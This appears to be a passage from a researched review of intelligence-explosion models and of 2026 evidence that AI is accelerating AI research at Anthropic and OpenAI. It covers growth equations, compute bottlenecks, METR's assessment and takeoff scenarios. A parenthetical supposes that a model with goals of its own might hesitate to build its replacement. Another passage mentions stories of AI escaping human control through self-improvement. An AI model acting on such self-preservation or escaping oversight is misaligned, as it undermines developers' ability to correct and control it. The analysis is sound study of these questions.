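Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration but is far from establishing it.

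In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast the loop would run if AI did all the research. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its original pace after about 17 months.

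The average λ of 1.40 is odd, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas Jones assumes that λ is at most 1. The ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady historical growth, but the two separate values can't. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is about 0.72 and the loop still accelerates, but less sharply. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

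Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the ratio could be wrong. Computing power grew quickly in the years the data cover, and some software improvements help mainly in very large models, so the estimates may credit software with gains that also required more chips. If so, the ratio is lower when the supply of chips is fixed. Two omissions could make the estimated ratio too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a headcount of AI researchers ignores the benefits of having cleverer ones. The data on research effort are also crude, because Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

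Tadepalli distinguishes more researchers from abler ones by splitting the loop into two parts, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, developers spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

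For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. This gives the ratio of 1.07 in the table. For capability, he uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. He estimates that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that had still required people. The resulting measure of returns, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

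Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and the loop exploded in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it reflects his choice of ranges. The result depends most on how quickly efficiency improves. The loop exploded in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

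Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the same threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, and that the recent gain was about 9% per point. They expect that gain to keep rising.

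### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on computer chips. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same chips, and many of those researchers might spend their time waiting to use them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether this shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, labour cannot replace experiments at all. The higher σ is, the more easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully.

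A formula for research output when σ is 0.5 and the two inputs matter equally shows the problem:

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, both measured relative to today, so output starts at 1. With ten times as much labour and the same computing power, output rises to 1.8. With a thousand times as much labour, output is still just below 2, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

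Research output also has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, and an explosion is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and an explosion again requires λ to be greater than β.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes, with σ at about 2.6. But the companies were also training ever larger models, and researchers may learn little about a large model from a small experiment. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of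 the largest models instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to about zero.

These results point to opposite conclusions, and we can't tell from the data which is right, partly because there are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that each company's computing power for research was always a third of its computing power for training. An error in that figure wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the ratio over time could distort both estimates, especially the second.

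More efficient software does not remove the second kind of bottleneck. If a new method halves the computing power needed for training, it does so for both an experiment and the full-sized model that the experiment is meant to imitate. Developers who then move on to a correspondingly more capable model can run no more experiments at its scale than they could at the previous model's scale. They need better ways of predicting a large model's behaviour from small ones. Researchers already make some such predictions, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve them.

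A ceiling on research output can also be high. Suppose the formula gives experiments a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and labour a weight of 0.9. Unlimited labour then makes research ten times as productive before the shortage of chips stops further gains. Progress would speed up greatly at first, even though the loop would not explode.

Limits on working in parallel could have a similar effect even if chips are plentiful. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the result of the one before, a million extra researchers cannot start the tenth step early. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, adds this limit to the standard model as a separate parameter and finds that it could delay a singularity. The exponent λ does not capture this limit, because in Jones's model adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there are already.

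### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped with the next one. In practice, developers have to build and train a new system before it can contribute, so the loop advances in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. His main result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that whether a singularity occurs depends on how the generation time changes.

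Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. The gains from successive generations add up to an infinite total.

Each generation adds only a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinite capability takes infinitely many generations. These fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total.

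The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that they add up to a finite time. Generations of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on take 2 years in total. Generations of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on have a total that grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation brings an astronomically larger gain than the last. The size of the gains matters little, because adding one point of capability per generation is enough for a singularity if generation times shrink fast enough.

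In 1985, the physicist and early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which computer speed has been doubling every two years and AI systems running on the computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year. Later doublings take six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series ends after four years. This is the case r = 2 in the growth equation.

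The model leaves out almost everything that could slow growth down. Each doubling of computer speed has needed more research than the last, and factories need time to produce new chips. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still proceed as Solomonoff described and take three years and nine months in total, but every later one takes three months. Growth is then exponential and no longer leads to a singularity. Even so, computers become 16 times as fast every year, compared with about 1.4 times before AI took over.

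Capability can grow faster than exponentially even if each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After two years, capability has risen almost 70-billion-fold, but it is still finite and will be on every later date.

The equation dA/dt = k·A^r does not allow faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, because in it all growth faster than exponential leads to one. More general continuous equations allow such growth only in a narrow range of cases. When the loop has steps that cannot become arbitrarily short, returns that increase with capability normally produce it. Ord points out that the monthly growth rate of AI capability could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in this pattern forever without a singularity, although many economic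 models would imply that one was approaching.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and new methods of making chips can take decades to develop. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools that guide its work, take only seconds, but they change so little of the system that Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

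He therefore thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generations. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some ceiling. Ruling out a singularity offers little reassurance, since even a constant tenfold speed-up of research can produce a fast takeoff.

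### Improvements that run out

A program can also improve itself once and then stop. *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, gives an example. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can carry out. Suppose a programmer has a crude compiler that produces slow programs, and writes the code for a better one that produces fast programs.

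The programmer first translates the new compiler with the crude one. The result produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the crude compiler made it. The programmer then uses this slow version to translate the new compiler's code again. The second version is fast as well, so the compiler has, in a sense, improved itself. If the programmer translates the code a third time, the output is identical to the second version. Further progress requires someone to think of a better way to translate code.

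Chiang's compiler example violates the second condition of Ord's theorem, since every gain after the first is zero. A program that can work on its own code therefore can't sustain a loop unless each round produces new ideas. Unlike a compiler, an AI that does research can look for methods its designers never thought of, and Chiang's example doesn't show how soon it would stop finding them.

A self-improvement loop may sustain its own acceleration for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This case lies between a single round of improvement and infinitely many. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose that a system spends half its computing power on one process and half on another, and that AI can improve only the first. Even if the first process no longer needs any computing power, the system becomes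 only twice as efficient. A process may also be near its own limit. If software already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, further work can at most double its performance.

A spurt could look exactly like the start of an explosion, because accurate measurements of r taken during it would be above 1.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad uses this gap between short-term and sustained growth to argue against the singularity hypothesis, his name for the claim that a sustained intelligence explosion will happen. For example, a well-known 1960 model closely fitted the history of world population with an accelerating curve, which predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projections Thorstad cites have the population leveling off at around 11 billion.

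He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits rule out many routes to improvement, and large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance.

Thorstad cites several fields as evidence for the first of these. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 newly approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and chips continued to improve only because companies spent far more on research. He adds that the decline comes from the problems and not the researchers, so replacing people with AI will not remove it.

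That is a good reason to include β in the growth equation, as models of the loop do. But the difficulty of finding ideas prevents acceleration only if it grows faster than the AI workforce can offset. Some estimates for AI software suggest that it does, and others suggest that it doesn't. This mixed evidence doesn't establish the singularity hypothesis, but it does conflict with Thorstad's view that the hypothesis's falsehood "should be uncontroversial".

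He argues that a program can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. He expects this to apply to self-improvement because hardware depends on mines, factories and power supplies, and because some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. He also points out that the smallest parts of the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that denser chips are harder to keep cool. These points count heavily against endless growth in hardware. They matter less for software improvements on existing chips, unless software is also near its limits.

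The argument about performance is weaker than it looks because it depends partly on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a survey in which computing power for chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, which, as Ord explains, is a logarithmic scale. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and both descriptions are equally correct.

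Ord also shows that a singularity does not depend on this choice of scale. Taking the logarithm of a quantity can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if the quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Ord's analysis does, however, support Thorstad's central complaint. Chalmers's argument for an explosion needs the proportionality thesis. He defended it by observing that Alan Turing's somewhat greater ability as a designer led to the computer, while an average person of the time would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, is not evidence about growth after many rounds of self-improvement. He makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who expects early improvements to come easily, for example by training AI on much more text. Thorstad finds this plausible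 but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue for long.

Ord derives the general version of this conclusion mathematically. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the entire future relationship between capability and the speed of progress, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm that it will. They cannot rule it out either, because slow growth can speed up later. Thorstad gives the hypothesis a low prior probability. That is reasonable for growth through many orders of magnitude, but much less so for a tenfold acceleration that lasts a few years, which Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck allows.

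### Fast takeoff without a jump

An accelerating loop can produce a fast takeoff without any sudden break. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, capability grows by an average of about 6% a month during the first doubling and about 11% a month during the fifth, but the growth rate changes little from one month to the next.

Davidson built an influential model of such a takeoff in 2023, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that could perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could perform all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value. His best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training the first. ("Effective" means that better algorithms count as well as more chips.)

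In the model, developers cross this gap by spending more on chips and by improving chips and algorithms. AI does a growing share of the research behind these improvements as its abilities increase, so each part of the gap takes less time than it would with human researchers alone. Davidson's median estimate for the whole takeoff was about three years, and he thought there was a roughly 25% chance that it would take less than one year.

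These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they date from before AI agents did much of the programming at AI companies, but the model's structure has held up better. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues have since extended the approach to feedback between software, hardware and the wider economy. They find, according to Chan and colleagues, that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

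## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

AI systems now do much of the programming at the leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect this to lead to full automation of AI research, perhaps with a rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published relevant figures on their own research. The loop in those figures works quite differently from the older idea of seed AI.

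### From seed AI to automated research

A seed AI improves by understanding itself. In a 2007 definition quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Yudkowsky wrote that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after the AI had gained general intelligence and broadly understood how it worked.

Modern AI systems are hard to understand. The network behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights. A training program, not a person, sets them by making many small adjustments until the network performs well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed". He compares the study of these networks to neuroscience, because researchers can identify small mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the whole system works. A model that could change its own weights would have the same problem, because it would not know which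 changes would make it better at reasoning.

This suggests that the old picture of a program that rewrites itself overnight is irrelevant to deep learning. A seed AI's abilities lie in code that it can read and rewrite, but a neural network's abilities lie in its weights. Rewriting the training program doesn't change an existing network, and training a new one takes a lot of time and computing power.

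The argument holds for an AI that edits its own mind, but a self-improvement loop doesn't require such an AI. Human researchers don't fully understand neural networks either. They build better ones by changing what goes into training and measuring the results, and an AI that could do their job could use the same method.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list five things that a self-improving system might change: its weights, training data, learning objective, architecture and code. In the 2010s, learning usually changed only the weights. More recent models also generate some of their own training data and grade their own answers. A system that changes all five and designs a series of more capable successors was still theoretical in 2025, according to Weston and Foerster.

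Improvements to the surrounding software can also contribute to the loop. Willison (2026) transcribed a video that Anthropic made for investors in November. In it, the company says that moving its Claude models to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that this year a Claude model did the job for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic also looks for what it calls compute multipliers. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed for a training run from, for example, 100 units to 25. Claude can help with such work without inspecting its own weights.

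Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. In automated research, the best answer is probably the whole research operation, including its staff, models and chips. An individual model does not improve but helps to build its replacement. (If it had goals of its own, it might hesitate to do so.)

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

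Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers the company's own work up to May 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the period up to August. Both companies rely heavily on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. "Merged" code has been accepted into the company's main codebase.

| Company | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Early 2025 to May 2026 | From a few per cent to over 80% |
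| Anthropic | Merged code per engineer per day | 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic | Output compared with having no AI, as 130 research staff estimated it | March 2026 | About 4 times as much (median) |
| Anthropic | How much faster Claude could make a small training program run | May 2025 to April 2026 | From about 3 times to about 52 times |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days; less than one before June |
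| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter | January 2025 to August 2026 | Highest in August 2026 |

The training-program test shows how good Claude has become at pursuing a goal that someone else has set. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. But Claude's 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

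Anthropic gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

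Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at catching researchers' mistakes, but the test doesn't show that its judgement is better than theirs.

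Staff at both companies still make the larger decisions. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. Agents also need help during tasks. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Anthropic likewise says that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

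### Faster coding and faster progress

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It has also found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a new bottleneck.

In a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, Thomas Kwa estimated how much the extra code might increase research output. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa concluded that every standard economic model he considered implied that research output had more than doubled. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

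The estimate assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old. But suppose that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, moving their coding hours to other work would only let researchers double their research and the code they needed. If they produced eight times as much code, most of the additional code would therefore contribute little. One reader of Kwa's note similarly described a team that can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

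A survey by METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value. People with AI tools may take on tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one type of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic says that this kind of work would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save the company four years of labour.

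People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI (METR, 2026). In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much larger, because the study missed developers and tasks that may have benefited more. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic thinks the fourfold estimate from its March poll was somewhat too high.

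### Looking for acceleration in the results

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. Epoch AI tracks their progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

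For two years the rise was close to a straight line. The first of these models, o1-mini, scored about 137, so two years at 14 points a year would lead to 165. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166. AI was doing a far larger share of the programming by then, yet the public trend had hardly changed. AI may still have made a difference, because progress might have slowed without it as ideas became harder to find.

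A single jump above the trend would not be enough to identify its cause either. AI might have sped up the research, but people might also have found a better training method, or the developers might have used more computing power or concentrated on skills that raise test scores. The scores also have measurement error. Epoch's 90% range for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, and five points is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

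Epoch AI finds that the acceleration of 2024 seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. At that time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. A new method can therefore make progress more than twice as fast with very little help from AI, so an acceleration does not necessarily mean that a self-improvement loop is responsible.

A change in which company leads can also look like acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share grew, without either company needing to speed up. Likewise, the best score on an index can start to rise faster when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead.

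Evidence from inside a company can rule out some of these explanations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

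Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but think that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI contributed 80% of the increase, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

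Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, could explain the public models. He thinks this explanation no longer works once the unreleased internal models are included.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*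 (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also find it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that METR has close ties to the industry. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it. Even so, an estimate based largely on secret evidence deserves less weight than one other researchers can reproduce.

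If METR is right, AI has greatly sped up research at one leading company. That is still not an intelligence explosion, because AI tools could double the pace of research once and then give no further boost. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but the extrapolation assumes the gains will keep compounding.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

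The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that they will. In his essay for Interconnects, he names three conditions for an explosion:

1. The loop is closed, so that models can keep improving themselves and producing new models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development. But he expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He calls this "lossy self-improvement".

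Lambert argues first that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work on a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors fits his argument, since the agents did extremely well on the measure they had, but their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

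He also expects each additional agent to contribute less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents running on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. OpenAI's record of human interventions and Anthropic's backlog of code reviews both suggest that human attention is already scarce. This scarcity would matter less if AI learned to assign and check the work itself, but Lambert expects models to run into the same problem.

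The last source of friction is organisational. Research competes with paying customers for computing power, and leaders must decide which projects get it. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to give AI billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments entirely on its own. He thinks this slows progress slightly, but is an important objection to stories in which AI escapes human control through self-improvement.

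Lambert's third condition is stricter than it needs to be. A loop can lose efficiency at every turn and still accelerate if the gains outweigh the losses. Duplicated effort in Jones's model is one such loss, and it doesn't prevent acceleration by itself. Lambert's examples are good evidence of losses, but he doesn't measure them against the gains.

METR's result is consistent with his forecast of roughly linear progress, because he expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step" as companies applied the new tools to the easiest problems. If the pace doubled again in 2027, that forecast would be much harder to defend.

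### The shortage of data

AI may also lack the data it needs to learn the rest of a researcher's job. Developers can produce unlimited training data when answers are easy to check. For example, a model can write and attempt many mathematics problems, and developers can train the next model on the solutions that pass a check. This works well for mathematics and much of programming.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that other research skills are different because much of the data needed to learn them does not exist. These skills include designing experiments, judging ideas, coordinating large projects and running enormous computing clusters, and the knowledge they require is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker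 TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He suspects that AI developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

Companies that supply training data already face shortages of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for AI models to practise on. Some of these tasks teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and very few people know enough about attacking AI systems to design them. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

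Davidson, whose takeoff model assumes that AI will gradually take over research, expects developers to overcome the shortage quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than a self-driving car needs, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. He thinks AI will probably find such a method soon after it takes over the research. A system that learned this efficiently could learn new fields from a few human examples. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way".

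The human example proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI can discover how to do it within months. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new approaches of this kind.

AI research has some advantages over other fields as a source of data. Programs are easy to test, the experts work at the companies that build the models, and every session with an agent can leave a record of what people tried and how it turned out. Anthropic built its test of research judgement from such records. Large decisions provide far fewer examples, since a company does only a few major training runs a year. A shortage of data is therefore most likely to hold AI back in the decisions that people still make.

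According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but METR changed its view several times during the assessment and may have missed some bottlenecks. The delays Reed describes could still appear later, when AI has taken over the work that is easy to check and has to learn the rest.

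## How one new design could produce a fast takeoff

Shortages of data and of researchers' attention can slow a takeoff that depends on automating AI research. They matter much less if people find a new learning method themselves and the first large system they train with it is far more capable than any earlier system. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists technological paradigm shifts and recursive self-improvement as separate pathways to superintelligence.

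### From a discovery to a jump

A one-off jump of this kind happens in three steps:

1. Researchers find a method that learns much more from the same computing power or experience than existing methods do.
2. The chips and data that the method needs already exist.
3. The researchers run the method at full scale for the first time, and the resulting system is far more capable than any earlier one.

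The second step largely determines how abrupt the jump is. Suppose the method needs a cluster of chips ten times larger than any in the world. Companies would train smaller versions while they built the cluster, and capability would rise gradually over those years. But if a large enough cluster is already running older models, the developers can go from small tests to a full run within weeks. Those chips are a hardware overhang, which lasts until someone finds a method that can exploit it.

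The overhang also matters after training, because developers can copy a trained system. Byrnes expects that when the first human-level AI appears, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them at human speed.

A data overhang works in a similar way. A system that learns better than its predecessors can get more out of the same books and scientific papers. Existing papers can also help developers. Byrnes points to roughly 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, which nobody can yet turn into a working AI. He expects that once researchers understand in outline how the brain solves problems, these papers will help them quickly fill in whatever is missing.

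Research on language models suggests that an overhang can also make a jump larger. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Their research group, MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the estimated gain to innovations whose advantage grows with computing power.

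For example, suppose a new method is 3 times as efficient as the old one on a small computer and 300 times as efficient on the largest cluster. If researchers find it while all computers are small, they get a threefold gain at first, and the rest arrives gradually as they build bigger machines. If they find it when the largest cluster already exists, they can get the whole 300-fold gain at once.

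### The gaps below and above the new design

The jump to a new design covers part of the distance between the old best system and the ceiling, so self-improvement can cover only what remains.

Suppose the old best system has a capability of 1 and the ceiling is 1,000. The table below shows what happens if the new design starts at 2, 30 or 500, assuming the first doubling after the jump takes 12 months. It covers two values of r, the exponent that measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress.

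| New design starts at | Gain from one training run | Doublings left | Time to the ceiling if r = 1.2 | Time to the ceiling if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2-fold | About 9 | 66 months | 200 months |
| 30 | 30-fold | About 5 | 46 months | 81 months |
| 500 | 500-fold | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |

A design that starts at 2 is an ordinary good result. Nearly all of the remaining progress depends on the self-improvement loop, and a fading loop takes over 11 years longer than an accelerating one. A design that starts at 500 has made almost all of its gain in a single training run, and the value of r makes no difference because only one doubling is left. This near-optimal start is the most abrupt case in the table, even though self-improvement contributes the least to it.

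The times in the table are probably too short, because the growth equation has no ceiling and real progress would presumably slow down near one. How the steps compare in size also depends on the scale. The 500-fold jump is much larger than the last doubling as a ratio, but each adds about 500 points.

A large jump is a fast takeoff only if it crosses the human range. If human ability were at 5,000 on this scale, a system at 500 would be only a remarkable tool. Anyone who predicts a takeoff from a single design therefore has to argue that the design will start far above both the previous best system and people.

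### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His test for general intelligence is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help, as groups of people can. He thinks the developers of language models make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing power and research, and he doesn't expect this to produce superintelligence.

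Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections and learns everything else. The design also has to fit in the genome. The human genome has three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is enough to specify a learning algorithm but far too little to store everything an adult knows.

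Humans used one brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with the problems our ancestors faced on the savannah. There are now eight billion copies of that design. An ordinary person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without needing a brain specially designed for the job.

Byrnes expects a single general AI design to learn each job for itself, so nobody will need to adapt it to each industry. He thinks most forecasts overlook this possibility. Economists tend to expect that engineers will have to do the adapting, and many AI researchers expect that AI eventually will. If Byrnes is right, much of the research that a self-improvement loop is supposed to speed up is unnecessary.

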